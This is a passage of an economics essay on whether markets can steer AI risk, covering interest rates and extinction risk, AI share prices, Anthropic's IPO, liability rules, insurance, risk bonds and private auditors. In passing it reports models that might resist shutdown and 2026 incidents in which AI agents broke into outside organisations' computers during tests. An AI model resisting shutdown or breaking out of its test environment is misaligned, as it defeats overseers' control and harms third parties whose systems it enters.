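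Investors don't know when or whether transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. They assumed a 2% to 4% chance each year that it would arrive, and a 15% chance that it would then kill everyone. This raised the predicted 30-year rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon or the bond market was badly wrong.

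In their calculation, interest rates also barely depend on whether the AI is safe. When they raised the chance that it would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Even if bond investors were perfectly informed, society could therefore learn from interest rates that something enormous was coming, but hardly anything about whether it would be good or bad.

The theory has exceptions. People may save more when the future becomes less certain, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues add that growth might not raise rates if AI brings new products worth saving for, or if people care only about being richer than their neighbours. Neither of the last two exceptions would stop a risk of extinction from raising rates.

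AI's predicted effect on interest rates depends heavily on a model's assumptions, as two models by the same economist show. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over all human work and that its earnings will go to people in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. Lenders then demand more interest, because money they have lent doesn't win them a share of those earnings. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for shares. But in a later model of Maresca's, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, even though growth accelerates from 2% to 11%.

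### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in interest rates around news about AI might be easier to interpret than the level of rates, which depends on many other things. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI or DeepSeek released a major model. They measured how bond yields (the return a buyer gets at the current price) changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. They started before the release because some outsiders had tried the models early. They compared the median change with the medians for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates.

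Most yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points. For 30-year government bonds, just under 4% of the random sets showed a change at least as large in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For one-year bonds, 23% did. Yields fell unusually often around releases, but their moves were no larger than usual. Andrews and Farboodi had expected large moves in both directions, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them.

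They interpret the fall using a theory much like the one above. Investors seem to have lowered their forecasts of growth, or come to think an extreme outcome less likely, or both. If their growth forecasts didn't change, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.2 percentage points. The extreme outcomes are extinction and a world so abundant that nobody needs savings. Savings are useless in both, so bond prices can't show which one investors have in mind.

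Investors may not have been disappointed by the new models, even though that is the obvious explanation. Around the same releases, people on the forecasting site Metaculus began to expect a weak form of general AI sooner, though not a more demanding form. If investors thought the same way, they may have been impressed by the technology but pessimistic about its effect on the economy.

Both sets of findings rely on the theory that transformative AI would raise interest rates. On that theory they fit together fairly well, since low rates suggest that investors gave such AI little weight in 2022, and falling yields suggest that they gave it less after most releases. But in Maresca's later model, transformative AI slightly lowers yields on bonds of every length, so the same fall could mean that investors had started to take it more seriously. The evidence on yields also comes from only fifteen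 dates. The result for 2024 alone was no longer statistically significant by the end of the period, and Andrews and Farboodi can't rule out that something else moved yields at the same time.

### Betting on extinction

An insurance policy or a bet that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worth nothing, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

An investor can bet instead that other people will come to share her fear. If they do, interest rates should rise and existing bonds should lose value. Chow and colleagues estimate that a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would fall by about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points, and anyone who had bet against it would profit. But the bet helps her only if others become alarmed while she still has time to spend the winnings. She gets nothing if the catastrophe comes without warning, and if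 it comes after many quiet years, she may already have run out of money and closed the bet.

Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can gain by borrowing, even if nobody else ever agrees with her. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and a bank will lend her $10 without interest. On average she expects to repay only $5, so she should borrow the money and spend it now. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and she gains only the chance to spend some money sooner. A few well-informed pessimists would therefore have little effect on interest rates. For rates to move much, savers with a large share of the world's wealth would have to change their behaviour.

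Share prices are even less informative than interest rates. Suppose a share and a bond carry no ordinary risks and will each be worth $110 in a year if humanity survives. An investor who is sure of survival might pay $100 for either. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction, she will pay only $95 for either, which raises her required return from 10% to about 16%. She may save less, but she has no reason to sell the share and buy the bond, so the danger doesn't make an AI company's shares any cheaper than other investments.

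Expectations of rapid growth push share prices up by raising companies' expected profits, but they also raise interest rates, which pushes share prices down by making future profits worth less today. Chow and colleagues therefore regard share prices as a poor guide to when investors expect transformative AI.

### Fears that raise AI share prices

Investors can protect themselves much better against losing their jobs to AI than against extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares to protect themselves. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and warns there that one of the paper's three propositions is incorrect as written. The other two, which concern share prices, don't depend on it.

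In the main example, there is a 1% chance each year that AI suddenly raises total output by 50% but halves the fraction that goes to ordinary households, leaving them with 75% as much to spend as before. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy, so their shares pay most when households most need the money. Investors will therefore pay 26.5 times the annual dividend for AI shares, but only 13.3 times for other shares.

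A risk of extinction can narrow this gap when it comes from the same advances that would make AI companies rich, because it eliminates some of the futures in which AI shares would be most valuable. If one in five of these sudden advances killed everyone, AI shares would be worth 20.5 times their dividends and other shares 12.0 times. An outsider would struggle to detect this effect, because slightly lower hopes for profits would change prices in the same way.

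The different risks can push a lab's share price in opposite directions:

| Risk | How an investor could profit from foreseeing it | Likely effect on a lab's share price |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand or expensive computing | Bet against the lab's shares | Lower |
| An accident followed by lawsuits and lost customers | Bet against the lab's shares | Lower |
| AI replaces workers | Buy AI shares | Higher |
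| Extinction | Only if other investors become alarmed in time | Uncertain, and hard to detect |

A programmer who fears that AI will replace her may sensibly buy Anthropic shares as protection. If enough people do this, the share price rises and Anthropic can raise money more cheaply to build the AI they fear. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that markets will steer AI. The protection is also incomplete, since she can't buy the founders' holdings or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

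### Anthropic's first week of trading

Anthropic warned investors about its technology in unusually stark terms. Nearly a third of its 335-page prospectus describes risks, which, according to CBS News, include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down. Companies going public usually list every risk they can think of, partly because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed, so an investor could easily have treated this warning as a formality.

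Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its initial public offering. They rose by as much as 34% when trading opened on 19 November 2026 and closed at just over $97, even though the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Investors already knew about the warning when they agreed to pay $83, because the prospectus had been public for more than two weeks. Banks also tend to price new shares below what they expect them to trade at, so a first-day rise is normal. The rise therefore doesn't mean that investors had considered the warning and dismissed it.

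On 24 November Anthropic's shares closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* links the fall to stretched valuations, the cost of data centres and rising interest rates, and mentions cheaper rival models as a further risk. By then pessimists could bet against the company. Traders exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts by noon that day, some to bet on further losses and others to bet on a recovery, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026).

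Anthropic's share price contains information about dangers that would hurt the company, but outsiders can't easily extract it. Suppose investors learn that a disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic has become one percentage point more likely. A share worth $82 should fall by about 82 cents. That change is hard to detect when the price can fall by $5.69 in a day, as it did on 24 November, with no immediately clear cause. The 82 cents would also reflect only shareholders' losses, not the harm to everyone else.

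Market prices offer little evidence of how investors judged the incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into outside organisations' computers during the labs' own tests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares between July and September, so neither had a market price that could react. The share prices of their listed investors are a poor substitute. If the news had cut Anthropic's value by 10% from its May valuation of $965 billion, a 14.7% stake like Amazon's would have lost about $14 billion, less than 1% of what Amazon is worth.

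Investors paid more for Anthropic after these incidents than before them. At around $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. But its revenue had grown rapidly since May, so the higher valuation doesn't show that investors thought the incidents were unimportant.

### Is a quiet market reassuring?

Some people take normal market prices as evidence that AI isn't very dangerous. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) made a similar argument about whether transformative AGI would arrive at all. It pointed out that the one-year real interest rate was 1.2% and the 30-year rate 1.6%, and that other asset prices looked normal. The 30-year rate is the better evidence, because in the standard theory a one-year rate mostly reflects what people expect over the next year.

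The part about asset prices is out of date. By November 2026 investors were valuing Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, and some estimates put that year's spending on AI at more than $1 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). These figures show that investors expect large profits, but AI could produce those without transforming the economy or endangering anyone.

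The argument from interest rates deserves more weight, because it doesn't require anyone to win a bet on extinction. People who expected to die soon would save less, which would raise interest rates. Low rates are reassuring only to the extent that investors would notice the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that rates would be certain to stay low if it didn't. Seeing low rates should reduce her estimate to 11% if a real danger would have a 50% chance of alarming investors enough to raise rates, but only to 18% if it would have a 10% chance.

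Even if investors were well informed, interest rates would reveal only very large risks. A 0.1% annual risk of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people, and most governments would presumably want to reduce it. By the formula above, a risk of that size would raise the real interest rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The American 30-year real rate rose by about two percentage points in 2022, and Chow and colleagues think inflation, the war in Ukraine and monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. Nobody could have detected a 0.1-point change among those effects. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect extinction or explosive growth within a few years, but very weak evidence that the risk is small enough to ignore.

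If investors did become alarmed and interest rates rose, labs wouldn't necessarily take more care. Data centres would cost more to finance, which would probably slow AI down. But higher rates can also lead a lab to skip testing that pays off only later. The lab in the earlier example of a one-year delay would not wait if its investors required a return above 12%, and a 5% chance of extinction could raise the required return from 10% to about 16%.

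## Liability, insurance and audits as ways to price the missing costs

A defender of markets can accept that prices leave out much of the harm AI could do, but argue that the law can make prices include it. In an earlier example, a lab stopped testing a model after four weeks because later weeks mostly protected outsiders. If the lab had to pay for outsiders' losses, it would test for twelve weeks, the best length for the lab and outsiders together. No official would need to know what the tests involved.

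The best argument that markets can steer AI is probably that charging labs for the harm they do makes use of things that labs know and governments don't. Suppose two labs each do an expected $100 million of harm to outsiders a year. One could prevent it with $20 million of better security, while the other would have to delay a product at a cost of $150 million. A rule requiring both to prevent the harm would cost them $170 million. If they had to pay for the harm instead, one lab would improve its security and the other would compensate its victims, at a total cost of $120 million.

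### Four ways to turn a risk into a cost

Tomei and colleagues describe four instruments that could make labs feel risks as costs: insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence.

Insurers can reward safety with lower premiums. If a lab has a 5% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $200 million in damages, an insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected damages. If better monitoring cuts the chance to 2%, the premium can fall by $6 million, so the lab has a reason to spend up to that much a year on monitoring. Tomei and colleagues point to owners of commercial property in disaster-prone areas, who installed new roofs when their premiums rose. Some owners also chose higher deductibles, which lower the premium without strengthening the roof.

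An audit works through reputation. An outside firm examines a company's controls, and customers or investors who dislike the results go elsewhere or demand better terms. During the pandemic, the video-calling company Zoom faced criticism for weak encryption, hired security firms to examine its systems and then strengthened them. But Zoom's customers wanted to keep their own calls private, and they would have had much less reason to leave over a danger to strangers.

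In procurement, a large buyer sets a standard, and a supplier that falls short loses the contract. NASA's strict reliability requirements for the Apollo programme shaped how its contractors built things for decades. Such standards can shut out smaller suppliers that can't afford to comply. A powerful buyer may also want less caution, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Due diligence is the investigation investors do before putting money into a company. If they find a serious danger, they pay less or don't invest. Tomei and colleagues give the example of BP. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. They credit investors with pressing BP afterwards to disclose more and to spend $5 billion a year on shifting to renewable energy. The example is weaker than it seems, because investors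 had evidently not priced in the danger before the spill, and BP sharply cut its plans for renewables in 2025.

All four instruments depend on good information. Tomei and colleagues suggest that an investor's aversion to risk, λ, changes with how much less she knows than the company does:

λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(s × I)

Here I is the gap in knowledge, λ₀ is the investor's aversion to risk when she is fully informed, and s is positive if ignorance makes her more cautious and negative if it makes her bolder. The project described at the start, with an expected return of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $4 billion, was worth $8 billion to an investor with a λ of 0.5. If I is 1 and s is 0.5, λ rises to 0.82 and the project's value falls to $6.7 billion. If s is −0.5, λ falls to 0.30 and the value rises to $8.8 billion. Better disclosure could therefore either increase or reduce investment in a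 lab.

Even well-informed insurers and investors count only the losses that they or the lab will bear. An insurer charges nothing for a harm that no victim can sue over. These instruments therefore depend heavily on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, except in procurement, where a buyer can demand whatever standard it likes.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, a victim has to show that the lab took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, B, is less than the chance of the accident it would prevent, P, times the loss, L:

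B < P × L

If a $2 million test would prevent a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, it saves an expected $5 million, so skipping it is negligent.

Under strict liability, an AI lab pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

If courts knew as much as labs do, either rule would lead the lab in the earlier example to test for twelve weeks. In practice, a court might look at what other labs do and accept four weeks as reasonable. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to judge the lab's care, although the victim must still prove that the model caused the harm. The European Commission proposed making this easier for victims of AI to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

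The two rules can also lead a lab to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Suppose a model would earn a lab $300 million and, even with all reasonable care, do $400 million of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, a careful lab pays no damages and releases the model. Under strict liability, the lab would lose $100 million, so it doesn't release it. Strict liability seems to have the advantage here if the pace of AI is itself dangerous. But if the model would also bring $500 million of benefits to people who never pay for it, strict liability would prevent a release that would make society better off.

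### Harms too large to pay for

Neither rule works well when a lab is judgment-proof, meaning that the damages are more than it can pay. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Gabriel Weil, 2026) puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion, about ten times what Anthropic was worth when it listed its shares. If a lab of that size could cut the chance of a similar disaster by 0.1 percentage points, Americans would gain an expected $16 billion, but the lab would save only about $1.5 billion in expected damages, so it would refuse to spend $2 billion on the precaution.

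The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a lab may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the $2 billion precaution reduces the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, it cuts the lab's expected damages from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, which saves the lab less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a lab that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it has reason to spend the $2 billion to avoid the full $3 billion. This advantage disappears if the court can't tell which precautions were reasonable.

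Weil has proposed a way around the problem. A court can't collect $16 trillion after a catastrophe, but it can collect a large sum after a smaller accident that might have become one. He wants courts to award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, in these near misses. The award would be large enough to make the lab bear the risk of the catastrophe that its practices nearly caused. In simplified form:

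punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe / chance of a near miss

Take the earlier $1 billion precaution, which removes a 0.01% chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe and so prevents $5 billion of expected harm. Suppose it would also remove a 10% chance that the model breaks out of a test and does $100 million of damage to a hospital's computers. The lab's reasons to pay for the precaution are then:

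| What the lab saves, on average | Ordinary damages only | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value in a catastrophe | $130 million | $130 million |
| Damages for the hospital's loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Punitive damages of $50 billion | $0 | $5 billion |
| Total | $140 million | $5.14 billion |

The lab buys the precaution if it faces punitive damages, but not if it faces only ordinary damages. The court doesn't need the exact probability of either event, only the ratio of the expected harm from the catastrophe to the expected harm from the smaller accident, which is 500 here. But experts could easily disagree about that ratio by a factor of ten or more.

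The method also works only if near misses give some warning of catastrophes. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the award would be $50 billion, which Anthropic has enough cash to pay. If the chance were 0.1%, the award would have to be $5 trillion, more than any lab is worth.

American courts probably couldn't make such an award today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the hospital's loss, or $900 million, would add only $90 million to the lab's expected costs, so the precaution would still be unprofitable. Very large awards would also give labs a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would need strict reporting rules.

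There may be plenty of cases. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weil argues that safeguards and containment failed there in the same way they would in the worst catastrophes.

### Insurers as private regulators

Once a company is liable for harm, its insurer has reasons to make it safer. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) writes that an insurer can charge careful clients less, refuse to cover anyone who doesn't meet a safety standard, inspect or monitor its clients, and reject claims from those who were reckless. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, though he did the research before joining.

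A common objection to insurance is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay for their accidents. Trout accepts the danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when people had too little reason to be careful in the first place. Suppose a fireproof roof costs $1,000 and saves its owner $600 in expected damage and the neighbours $900. The owner won't buy it, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood would save $1,500, so it could profitably pay for the roof. If the insurer covered only 30% of the neighbours' losses, it would save $870, which is too little to justify paying for the roof.

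Trout repeats several historical cases from an article he wrote with AIUC's founders, Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Weil uses some of the same ones. The main cases are:

| Danger | What insurers did | Result claimed |
|---|---|---|
| House fires in Philadelphia, from 1752 | Encouraged brick building and improved firefighters' equipment | The city could grow more safely |
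| Electrical fires, from 1894 | Backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies products | Its mark became a trusted sign of safety |
| Car crashes, from 1959 | Funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags | Contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century |
| Workplace injuries, from the 1910s | Sent inspectors and safety engineers to employers | Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 |
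| Nuclear accidents, from 1957 | Modelled accidents, rated safety and inspected plants | Critical safety incidents fell by more than 90% |

These cases show that insurers often did useful work, but not how much of the improvement they caused. Road deaths per mile had been falling for decades before insurers founded their highway safety institute in 1959, and better roads and seat-belt laws also helped. Factory inspections increased rapidly after new laws made employers pay for injuries. Philadelphia and the early years of Underwriters Laboratories are better examples of a market acting by itself, but in those cases the people buying insurance owned the buildings that might burn.

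The nuclear case suggests that insurers can price a danger with little history. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000.

Insurers have also made serious mistakes. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, some insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments they didn't understand, which made those investments more attractive to investors. Insurers can also protect themselves without protecting anyone else. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company attacked, because a written report could help prove negligence. That lowers the risk of paying damages but makes another attack more likely to succeed. Trout therefore favours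 strict liability for certain catastrophic harms, so that insurers would gain more from preventing accidents than from arguing about fault.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI coverage in ways that encourage safety. AI changes quickly, so past losses may be of little use in predicting future ones. Trout replies that insurers can test models directly, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. Even if insurers based premiums only on a lab's size and how widely people used its models, a lab would pay more as it expanded. Such premiums could slow AI down, but they wouldn't reward a lab for being careful.

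### What insurers cover now

So far, many insurers have refused to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims tied to businesses' use of AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some apply to any loss "arising out of" AI-generated output, which could include accidents in which AI played only a small part.

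An insurance exclusion acts somewhat like a price signal, since a business that can't insure its chatbot may hesitate to use it. But the exclusion gives a lab no reason to improve a particular model, because it applies to every model, however carefully built.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbot errors. These policies are often narrow. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Since nobody can fully explain a frontier model, that exclusion could leave a customer with very little cover. Ordinary cyber policies usually exclude injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*.

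AIUC wants insurers to set conditions for covering AI instead of excluding it. It has published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which it combines with audits and insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that smaller AI companies will have to meet such standards because large customers won't buy from a supplier without insurance. They cite a precedent from 2023, when Microsoft promised to cover copyright claims against customers over their use of its AI tools. Within months OpenAI and Adobe had made similar promises. Competition spread these promises quickly, but the customers were asking for protection against lawsuits they might face themselves.

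Labs need insurance for much larger losses but can't buy enough of it. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the insurance industry as a whole. The company also warns that it may be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Investors therefore bear much of this risk, up to the value of their shares, and outsiders bear the rest.

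Trout would like the labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each lab would then lose money when a rival had an accident, so it would have a reason to insist on precautions across the industry. A mutual could also make it easier for labs to cooperate, because American insurers are exempt from much of federal competition law. Without a mutual, Trout expects the biggest companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft already do, and a subsidiary has no authority to tell its parent to slow down.

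### Bonds that pay out after an accident

In a related proposal, labs would sell AI risk bonds, similar to the catastrophe bonds insurers use to share the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes with investors. A lab would define a harmful event in advance, and investors would put money into a locked account. The money would go to the victims if the event happened, and back to the investors with a return if it didn't.

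Investors who don't mind risk would require a return of:

R = r / (1 − p)

Here r is what a safe investment pays back per dollar, and p is the chance of the event. If r is 1.04 and p is 2%, R is about 1.061, a return of 6.1%. If the lab cuts p to 1% by improving its safety, the return falls to 5.1%. On a $1 billion bond, that saves the lab nearly $11 million a year. Cautious investors would demand a higher return, and they would reward a lab for making its models more predictable as well as safer.

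The bonds have two advantages. The money for victims is already in the account, so they would be paid even if the lab went bankrupt. The public could also use the bond's price to estimate how likely one particular accident is, which is very hard to do from a lab's share price.

However, the proposal relies on investors to punish labs that define the event too narrowly. Investors would have little reason to do so, because a narrow definition makes them less likely to lose their money. They might accept a lower return on a bond that almost never paid victims. A government or another outside body would probably have to write the definitions. It might also have to make labs sell the bonds, since a lab gains little by setting aside money for damages it could never pay. $16 trillion is also far more than investors are likely to lock away for this purpose.

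### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Governments could also require labs to buy oversight from private regulators, as Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to achieve them. These companies would compete for the labs' business by finding cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licences of companies that failed.

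Two American states adopted parts of this idea in 2026. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to set criteria, by the start of 2028, for "independent verification organizations" that will assess the risks of AI systems. The law is much weaker than a regulatory market because no lab has to hire these organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit, an audit that met the state's standards would be relevant but would not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports.

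Connecticut's law sets up a pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Weil says their certificates would help companies in court without shielding them entirely. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would go further and require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

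Weil objects that an auditor who depends on a lab for business has a reason to be lenient. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, which gave high ratings to investments that later collapsed. California's law forbids auditors from accepting fees that depend on the audit's result. That helps, but a lab that dislikes a strict report can still hire a different auditor the next year.

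Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a lenient auditor's licence. To do that well, officials would need enough expertise to check the auditor's work, and the main reason for using private auditors was that governments lack it. Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they insist on an honest test. With AI, many of the likely victims are not the people buying it.

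He would instead require labs to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the checking. Suppose a lab pays an auditor $5 million a year and will leave if the report is too harsh. The auditor risks losing that $5 million if it is strict, but little besides its reputation if it is lenient. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $500 million loses an expected $10 million if it overlooks a flaw that makes a full claim two percentage points more likely. The insurer could hire the same experts as the auditor, but they would be working for a company with a financial reason to find the flaw.

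This seems a good answer for accidents that an insurer can afford. It does much less for catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. Like the lab, the insurer couldn't pay the full damages. If a lab carries $10 billion of cover, a 0.01% chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe adds only about $1 million to the insurer's expected costs, while the expected harm to everyone is $5 billion.

One of Weil's two replies is to make every frontier lab pay a share when any of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor. Five labs worth $1.3 trillion each could pay at most $6.5 trillion between them, still far less than $50 trillion, but sharing liability would give each lab a strong interest in its rivals' safety.

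His other reply is that the precautions against ordinary and extreme accidents are largely the same. If the $1 billion precaution also made a $10 billion accident ten percentage points less likely, it would save the insurer $1 billion on average, enough to cover its cost. The argument is fairly convincing for model theft and for agents that break out of tests, since small incidents of both kinds seem likely to come before large ones. It is less convincing for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because there might be no smaller accidents for an insurer to pay for.

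### How much of this is the market's doing?

If these measures worked, it would be hard to say whether the market or the law was steering AI. Insurers can price a harm only after a legislature or court has decided that it counts, who must pay for it and how much a death or a stolen medical record is worth. In the testing example, the length of testing depends directly on such decisions:

| Share of outsiders' losses that the lab must pay | Weeks of testing |
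|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Half | 8 |
| All | 12 |

The lab would do the first four weeks of testing for its own commercial reasons. It would do the other eight because of the law, and if a court undervalued outsiders' losses by half, it would drop four of those eight. Competition doesn't correct the court's mistake, because the lab's rivals face the same charge. The market does give each lab a reason to find the most useful tests, and customers a reason to give up a product that isn't worth its full cost.

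Hutt's definition of consumer sovereignty leaves out any power that people hand to political institutions, so by that definition, people who ask a legislature to charge labs for harm are acting as citizens, not as consumers. A defender of markets could object that all markets depend on law, and that drivers influence carmakers even though courts enforce contracts. But contract law mostly enforces what buyers and sellers have chosen, whereas damages for harm to strangers make buyers and sellers pay for something neither chose.

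Even when a legislature decides that someone must answer for the harm, insurers' judgment could still matter a great deal in determining which labs have to wait. Suppose the law requires every lab to carry $10 billion of cover, and insurers will not cover one lab's next model for less than $3 billion a year because they distrust the lab's security. The lab postpones the model, which Weil would regard as the system working. Insurers' prices would give little guidance about a catastrophe that no lab or insurer could pay for, so a government that wanted more caution would have to choose the precautions itself.

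## Whose money counts, now and after automation

Citizens each have one vote when they elect a legislature that charges labs for harm, whereas customers and investors have influence in proportion to their money. This makes it doubtful that their influence counts as society's, as the representation premise requires. Some economists nevertheless think spending represents people better than voting does.

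### The market as a daily election

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises gave the most confident version of this view in *Human Action* (1949). He wrote that business owners are at the helm but the consumer is the captain, because owners who ignore consumers lose money and eventually their businesses. He described owners as trustees whom consumers appoint in "an election daily repeated".

Mises thought that comparing a penny to a ballot understated how much say the market gives people. In an election, he argued, only votes for the winning side shape policy, whereas every penny spent in a market influences what is produced. Publishers print detective stories for the majority but also lyrical poetry for a few, and bakers make bread for people on special diets.

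The American economist James Buchanan made a more careful comparison in a 1954 essay, later translated into French as *Vote et marché*. He asked how buying and voting would differ even if everyone had the same income, and found several advantages in buying:

- **Certainty:** a shopper who picks a loaf gets that loaf, while a voter can't know which option will win.
- **Responsibility:** a shopper pays for her own choice and can't leave it to others. A voter can abstain, and bears almost none of the cost of voting badly.
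- **Flexibility:** a shopper can divide her income among hundreds of goods, but a voter can rarely divide a vote.
- **Minorities:** nobody overrules a shopper's dollar, while a voter may have to live with a result she voted against.

Much of what labs sell fits this description, since lawyers and programmers can each buy their own tools without winning a vote.

Buchanan defined freedom narrowly, as the absence of coercion, so he regarded unequal incomes as an inequality of power, not of freedom. But he conceded that unequal power can make the market unacceptable, and often does. His solution was for citizens to vote first on how far to redistribute income and then on which decisions to leave to the market, so his case for dollar votes depends on those earlier ballots.

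Mises had a different answer to the worry that the rich have more votes. He accepted that they do, but argued that in a pure market economy they got them by serving consumers well, so the inequality comes from earlier rounds of voting. He made an exception for monopoly prices. Even without monopolies, his answer justifies wealth better than it justifies influence over AI. A family that got rich selling furniture evidently knew what furniture people wanted, but its customers never chose it to help decide how quickly AI should replace office workers.

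### What $10 million buys

A customer that spends $10 million a year counts as much as about 41,700 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The 250 or so organisations that spend at least that much with Anthropic together count at least as much as 10.4 million subscribers. If one of these organisations wants a faster model and 41,000 subscribers want a more cautious one, the lab risks slightly more revenue by disappointing the organisation. Someone who buys nothing has no influence of this kind, even if she loses her job to AI.

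These weights would do no harm if large customers wanted the same things as everyone else, and Mises gave a reason to think they often do. Shops and manufacturers pass their customers' orders on to their own suppliers, because a company that buys the wrong supplies loses business. A bank with five million account holders that spends $10 million on AI is spending $2 for each of them. If those customers want fewer mistakes in their statements, the bank will want a more accurate model.

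This is a good reply to the view that the bank acts like one very rich voter. But the bank has reason to act on people's wants only when they affect its sales. Its account holders rarely know which model it uses or how carefully the lab tested it, so they can't reward the bank for choosing a careful lab. If the bank replaces 500 clerks with AI, the account holders may get lower fees, but the clerks' wish to keep their jobs has almost no effect on what the bank buys. The bank also has most to lose if its richest account holders leave, so its choices may reproduce the inequality among account holders.

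Concentrated spending can be objectionable in itself. Hodgson (2025), in *Patterns, Prices, and Powers*, imagines someone who can't earn a living as a poet. The poet has little to complain about if nobody likes poetry, but if the reason is that one rich man, Mr. Moneybags, dislikes it and only his preferences matter, then the poet's life depends too much on another person. Hodgson finds "one dollar, one vote" much less troubling when people have roughly equal amounts of money. The market for AI lies somewhere between these extremes, since no single customer provides more than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

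### What people want as buyers and as citizens

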